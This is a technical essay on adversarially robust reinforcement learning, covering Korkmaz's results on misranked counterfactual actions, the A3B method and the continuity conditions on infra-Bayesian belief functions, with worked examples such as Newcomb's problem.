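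This loss differs from SA-DQN's in two ways. SA-DQN's penalty has a floor at -c, which Korkmaz's formula lacks. With the true values, the best action leads by at least 0.76 at every allowed observation, so for any c below 0.76 the penalty is already at its floor and the change cannot lower it. SA-DQN also multiplies the penalty by a weight between 0.005 and 0.02. Even without the floor, a weight of 0.02 would reduce the gain to less than 0.002, too little to offset the larger residual. A wrong order can still lower the full loss when disturbances are large and two inferior actions are nearly tied, but confusing those two actions loses little value.

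### The Atari experiments

Korkmaz tested how trained agents rank inferior actions on BankHeist, RoadRunner and Freeway. The agent had to take its second-ranked action in a fraction of states, chosen at random, and its top action in the rest. A separate test used the lowest-ranked action instead of the second. Korkmaz measured the drop in score on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the lowest possible score) and averaged it over all fractions, from none of the states to all of them.

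If an agent ranks its actions correctly, the second-ranked action should cost less than the lowest-ranked one.

| Game | Standard: second | Standard: lowest | Robust: second | Robust: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

For the robust agents, taking the second-ranked action reduced performance more than taking the lowest-ranked one in all three games. The standard agents ranked these two actions correctly in two games, while the difference on Freeway was about the size of the standard errors. The robust agents also assigned higher values to their best actions than the standard agents did, although both earned similar scores.

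The results suggest that robust training systematically reverses the ranking of counterfactual actions, rather than assigning them random values as Korkmaz concludes. If the values were random, taking the second-ranked action should reduce performance about as much as taking the lowest-ranked one. One possible cause of the reversal is that the penalty lowers the value of the strongest rival most, so a good second choice can end up ranked below worse actions, as happened to action 3 in the example.

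The test measures the critic's accuracy only indirectly. A Q-value predicts the return after a single departure from the top actions, whereas the test forces many departures in the same game. Two actions that do little harm when taken once could differ greatly in the harm they do when repeated. A more direct test would force one departure and compare the later rewards with the critic's prediction.

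The finding extends beyond one training method. Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* reports similar patterns for RADIAL on BankHeist and RoadRunner. The main paper also covers Optimal Robust Policy (ORP), which Haoran Li and others published in 2024. In all three methods, however, the same network estimates the values and chooses the actions.

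### The case for robust training

As long as a robust agent's top action stays the same, the values of its other actions have no effect on what it does. Under attack, an ordinary DQN playing Pong goes from winning every point to losing every point, while SA-DQN plays exactly as before. For someone who only needs the agent to play, wrong values for the other actions are a minor drawback.

The values of actions not taken matter more when an observation changes the top action, when an operator blocks that action, or when engineers reuse the critic for another purpose. They can also affect how researchers measure robustness. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate an agent's worst-case score by making it take, at each step, the action it ranks lowest among those an attack could cause. If the agent ranks its inferior actions wrongly, this estimate may be too optimistic.

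Robust training doesn't have to distort the critic. An earlier method, RS-DQN, trains a second network to copy the choices of an ordinary Q-network and applies the robustness constraints mainly to the copy. Under attack, it scored 32.5 on Freeway, compared with 30 for SA-DQN. On BankHeist, it scored 191, compared with 1,232 for SA-DQN, even though it faced a weaker attack.

PPO also uses separate networks for the policy and the critic, and Zhang and colleagues add their penalty only to the policy. On the simulated humanoid, this raised the reward under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074 and the reward without any attack from 5,271 to 6,624. Korkmaz's experiments suggest a trade-off, but they do not cover agents with separate networks, so the trade-off may be specific to methods where one network both chooses actions and estimates their values.

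ORP trains the critic to be accurate instead of widening the gap between actions. It proves that, under certain assumptions, some policy is optimal both with and without disturbances. In theory, the method minimises the largest Bellman residual over all allowed observations instead of the usual average. But it weights each residual by how often the agent takes that action in that state. Actions the agent rarely takes therefore count for little, which could explain why Korkmaz found ranking errors here too.

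Another objection is that these methods cover only a narrow range of disturbances. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested simple changes to the whole image, such as blurring, shifting and changes in brightness. Rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees reduced the score on BankHeist to 2 points. According to Korkmaz, agents with robust training were more vulnerable to several of these changes than standard agents. This doesn't contradict the certificates, since a slight rotation can change individual pixels by far more than 1/255.

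### Adversarial counterfactual error

Keeping the top action fixed doesn't protect an agent when an attack succeeds anyway. Planning for the worst possible state does, but it can make the agent too cautious. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) proposes that the agent consider how likely each true state is, given what it observes.

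Adversarial counterfactual error is the value the agent would have if its observation were correct and nobody interfered, minus its value given its beliefs about the true state and the adversary. "Counterfactual" here refers to a world without the attack, whereas Korkmaz uses the word for actions the agent did not take.

For example, a walker observes that it is well away from a ledge. Walking fast earns 1 if the observation is correct and 0 if the walker is at the edge, while walking slowly earns 0.95 either way. If the walker believes there is a 10 per cent chance it is at the edge, walking fast has an error of 0.1. Subtracting the error from the reward gives 0.9 for walking fast and 0.95 for walking slowly, so the walker walks slowly. If the chance is only 1 per cent, walking fast scores 0.99 and is the better choice. A worst-case planner would walk slowly in both cases.

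The exact error depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. Belaire and colleagues therefore minimise a substitute that adds up the differences in reward over time. They prove that it differs from the true error by at most gamma × K × Ξ/(1 - gamma), where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ is an upper bound on the TV between the next states expected from the observation and the observations that actually follow. With K at 100 and gamma at 0.99, this is 9,900 × Ξ, so the substitute is guaranteed to be within 10 of the true error only if Ξ is at most about 0.001.

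The agent also needs beliefs about the true state. In A3B, the better of two versions, it evaluates how disruptive the reported observation would be in each state near that observation. It considers a state less likely if the adversary could have reported a much more disruptive observation there.

The table shows average rewards for PPO, RADIAL and A3B. In the attacked columns, a second agent, trained against the finished policy, chose the disturbances.

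| Robot | RADIAL | A3B | PPO, attacked | RADIAL, attacked | A3B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,737 | 3,766 | 167 | 2,288 | 2,580 |
| Walker | 5,251 | 5,341 | 427 | 3,703 | 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,724 | 5,538 | -388 | 3,441 | 4,478 |
| Ant | 5,841 | 5,580 | -121 | 2,567 | 3,205 |

A3B did better than RADIAL on all four robots under attack, and lost some reward only on Ant when there was no attack. Another method, Protected, beat A3B under this attack on every robot except HalfCheetah, but it switches between several policies and needs hundreds of complete runs against the attacker to learn which to use. A self-driving car, for example, could not adapt this way because it cannot crash repeatedly while it learns. Without this adaptation, Protected did worse than A3B on all four robots.

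A3B's beliefs depend on a guess about how attackers choose their disturbances, and it provides no certificate for individual actions. Belaire and colleagues also did not test how well their agents rank the actions they don't take, so it is unknown whether this approach avoids the reversals that Korkmaz found.

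## A uniform bound as an axiom: infra-Bayesian belief functions

The agents in the last section planned against an adversary that changes what they observe. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) introduced in 2020, extends worst-case planning to everything the agent is unsure about. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result.

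*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a two-armed slot machine. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent knows nothing about what sets these probabilities. It pulls the second arm because that arm guarantees an average of at least 0.4, while the first guarantees only 0.3. Pessimism in offline learning follows a similar rule but derives its lower limits from a dataset.

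An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each environment on a list, and its guarantees usually assume that the true environment is on the list. That assumption fails if the environment contains the agent. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that reasons about improving itself but cannot have a perfect model of itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one property of the environment, such as "the second arm pays at least 40 per cent of the time", and leave the rest unspecified.

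### One constant for every policy

A history is an infinite sequence of actions and observations, and a utility function U gives each history a number. A belief function Θ takes a policy π and a utility function and returns the guaranteed expected utility:

Θ(π, U) = the lowest expected value of U under any distribution that the hypothesis allows for π

In a later version of the theory, the first condition on a belief function is that some finite number λ satisfies

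|Θ(π, U) - Θ(π, U')| ≤ λ × (the largest difference between U and U' on any history)

for every policy π and every two utility functions U and U'. This is the kind of bound that limits how much a fixed policy's value changes when the rewards change.

If the hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, λ is 1. To prove this, suppose U and U' differ by at most d on every history. Their expected values under any one distribution then also differ by at most d. So under the distribution that gives U' its lowest expected value, the expected value of U is at most Θ(π, U') + d. The guarantee for U cannot be higher than this expected value, so Θ(π, U) ≤ Θ(π, U') + d. Swapping U and U' gives the same limit in the other direction. No smaller constant works, because adding 0.1 to the utility of every history adds 0.1 to every guarantee.

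The constant for reward changes on the ledge was 100 because it was measured against the change in each step's reward, whereas λ is measured against the change in a whole history's total reward.

### How weights raise the constant

The theory also allows weighted measures. Each member of a set then consists of a distribution, a weight w ≥ 0 and a fixed bonus b ≥ 0, and its value for U is w × (expected U) + b. By the same proof, the constant is at most the largest weight.

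Weights above 1 can arise when the agent learns something. Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions. Under the first, a green light appears with probability 0.2 and outcome A follows. Under the second, it appears with probability 0.8 and outcome B follows. The agent sees a green light and counts the red-light case as worth 0.

The update keeps as weights the probabilities that the two distributions gave the light, 0.2 and 0.8. It then rescales them so that a utility of 1 on every history has a guaranteed value of 1. Dividing by 0.2 gives weights of 1 and 4, so the guarantee is the lower of U(A) and 4 × U(B). If U(A) is 1, raising U(B) from 0 to 0.25 raises the guarantee from 0 to 1, so the constant is now 4.

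The result depends on how the agent values the case it has ruled out. If it values the red light at 1, the first distribution gets a bonus of 0.8 and the second a bonus of 0.2. After rescaling, the guarantee is the lower of 0.25 × U(A) + 0.75 and U(B), and the constant is 1 again. In general, the agent uses its actual utility function to value what could have happened after a red light, so its plan after seeing the light agrees with the plan it would have made beforehand.

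### Large gaps between policies

The condition compares two utility functions under the same policy, so it does not limit how much the guarantee can change from one policy to another. In the ledge example, staying forever is worth 100 and stepping off at once is worth 1, yet the constant is 1 for both policies.

The gap can be even harder to limit when the environment responds to the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one. A predictor has already put money in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. In Aryal and colleagues' version, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the predictor is always right, taking one box earns 10 and taking both earns 1.

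The bound from the performance difference lemma fails here. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes earns 1 more, so the spread of Q is 1 and the bound would limit the change in return to 1. But switching from a policy of taking one box to a policy of taking both lowers the return by 9. The lemma assumes that the environment responds only to actions, whereas the predictor responds to the policy.

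### Continuity over policies

Kosoy and Appel therefore need separate conditions on how a belief function varies with the policy. They consider only deterministic policies, and define the distance between two policies as gamma to the power t, where t is the first time they act differently. If gamma is 0.99, policies that first differ after 1,000 steps are about 0.00004 apart.

In an ordinary environment with rewards between 0 and 1, this distance already limits the change in return. Two policies that agree for t steps earn the same rewards on average over those steps, so their returns differ by at most gamma^t / (1 - gamma), or 100 times their distance. This bound holds even in chaotic environments, but only because two policies whose first actions differ even slightly are at the maximum distance of 1.

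A predictor can break this limit by making today's reward depend on the agent's distant plans. The 2020 version of the theory restricts such dependence by requiring the set of possible distributions to change continuously with the policy. The Hausdorff distance measures this change. It is the furthest that any point in either set lies from the other set. For example, the intervals from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.4 to 0.8 are 0.1 apart. The distance between individual distributions gives little weight to differences that appear late in a history.

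This condition compares only members whose weight and bonus stay within the uniform bound, because in the 2020 version each set also contains members with unlimited weights. These members never affect the guarantee, but they can be arbitrarily far apart for two similar policies.

In iterated Newcomb's problem, the agent faces the same two boxes in every round. With gamma at 0.99, taking one box forever earns 1,000 if the opaque box is always full. The 2020 condition allows a predictor that fills the opaque box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. If the agent starts taking both boxes at round one million, nothing changes before about round 999,900. If it starts at round 1,000, it loses only about 0.11 out of the 1,000.

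Now suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent will take one box forever. An agent that plans to start taking both boxes at round 1,000 finds the opaque box empty from the first round, and its return falls from 1,000 to almost nothing. Postponing the switch to round one million brings the two policies closer together but doesn't reduce the loss, so the condition excludes this predictor.

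But continuity sets no numerical limit. It also allows a predictor that looks a million rounds ahead, and with that predictor, switching at round 1,000 again loses nearly all the value.

The later version replaces the Hausdorff condition with lower semicontinuity. For every continuous utility function, when a sequence of policies approaches a limit policy, the guarantee may jump down at the limit but not up. The predictor that rewards only taking one box forever still violates this condition, because that policy earns 1,000 while policies arbitrarily close to it earn almost nothing.

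Some hypotheses satisfy only the later condition, lower semicontinuity. Suppose the opaque box is always full for agents that will eventually take both boxes, but may be either always full or always empty for an agent that never will. The set of possibilities then grows suddenly at the limit, where the agent never takes both boxes, and this violates the Hausdorff condition. Lower semicontinuity still holds because adding possibilities can only lower the guarantee.

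### What the conditions make possible

The 2020 continuity condition ensures that an optimal policy exists. There is a sequence of policies whose guarantees approach the highest possible value. Because there are finitely many actions and observations, infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first step. Infinitely many of those must also agree on the second step, and so on. These agreements define a limit policy, and by continuity its guarantee equals that value.

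Lower semicontinuity alone doesn't ensure this. In the last example, suppose that taking both boxes also ends the game. Waiting one more round before taking both always earns more, because the agent collects another 10 first. But an agent that waits forever might find the box always empty, so its guarantee is 0, and therefore no policy is best.

Kosoy and Appel use the uniform constant for a different purpose, to restate an agent's beliefs from a third-person view in which the agent's policy is one more unknown fact about the world. In this view, the value of a utility function is its lowest guarantee over all policies, and the utility may depend on the policy as well as the history. By the proof above, if every policy has a constant of at most λ, the third-person valuation does too.

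Without a uniform constant, this restatement can fail. Suppose policy number n has weight n and the utility function is 1 for all other policies. Raising the utility for policy n from 0 to 1/n raises the third-person value from 0 to 1, a ratio of n. Since n can be as large as we like, the third-person valuation has no finite constant.

When the theory builds beliefs about an infinite history one step at a time, it requires a constant of at most 1 at each step, not just a finite one. The valuation of each step becomes the utility function for the step before it, so the constants multiply, as they do for the layers of a neural network. A constant of 1.01 per step grows to 2.7 after 100 steps and to about 21,000 after 1,000. Sets of probability distributions always satisfy the bound of 1.

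### A condition that limits the change between policies

One optional condition in the later version, x-pseudocausality, does limit how much the guarantee changes between policies. When hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, the condition requires that for every distribution a hypothesis allows under the first policy, it also allows one under the second policy within a total variation distance (TV) of p/x. Here p is the probability, under that first distribution, of a history in which the second policy would have acted differently, and x is a number above 0 and at most 1.

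If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the second policy's guarantee can exceed the first's by at most p/x, where p is taken from the first policy's worst distribution. An ordinary environment satisfies the condition with x = 1, since two policies produce the same histories with the same probabilities until they act differently. Newcomb's problem does too, because the agent always faces the choice, so p is 1.

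A predictor that bases a large reward on an unlikely situation needs a smaller x. Suppose it pays the agent now only if the agent would act well in an emergency, which later occurs with probability 0.01 whether or not the predictor pays. Changing the plan for the emergency changes the payment with certainty, so the TV is 1 while p is 0.01, and the condition holds only if x is at most 0.01.

This matters when replacing the predictor with an environment that responds only to actions. The new environment allows every prediction, including wrong ones, and gives the agent the maximum utility of 1 if its actions contradict the prediction. A worst-case planner can ignore wrong predictions if it has a good enough chance of contradicting them. The replacement preserves guarantees for utilities between 0 and x. In the emergency example, the agent's ordinary utilities would have to be at most 0.01.

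### Restatements and experiments

In later restatements, the uniform bound holds automatically. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, uses only closed, convex sets of probability distributions for simplicity, so the constant is always 1. If ordinary environments generate these sets, continuity over policies also holds automatically, because policies that agree for a long time produce the same early history in each environment. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses distributions whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the constant is also at most 1.

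Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian learner for problems without changing states. It stores a hypothesis as a finite list of weighted measures and compares a finite set of policies by their worst-case values. When the list held only one measure, the learner behaved exactly like a Bayesian learner in four slot-machine tests.

On the slot machine with unknown probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, as it should under the theory. Each Bayesian agent in that comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm, so the test shows that the Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, not that Bayesian agents must do worse.

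In a single round of Newcomb's problem, the learner took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. This is optimal because, with accuracy a, taking one box earns 10a on average and taking both earns 11 - 10a, and these are equal at 0.55. The learner had nothing to learn, since it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy.

In a third experiment, the agents had to learn which of two arms paid better. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent started with a fixed one. The table shows each agent's median regret, meaning how much less it earned on average than the best policy for the true world, and how often it lost 1,000.

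| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65.0% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Worst-case planning protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but did no better than planning with a correct one. In mostly safe worlds it had a high regret of 39.6, equal to the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times.

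None of these experiments tests the uniform bound. Aryal and colleagues don't measure the constant, and with finitely many policies and finitely many weighted measures, some finite constant always exists. Updates could still have raised the constant, as in the green-light example, but Aryal and colleagues don't report the weights. The experiments also don't test the continuity conditions, because those concern policies that differ only in the distant future and the Newcomb experiment has a single round. Iterated Newcomb's problem, with predictors that look further and further ahead, would be a more direct test.
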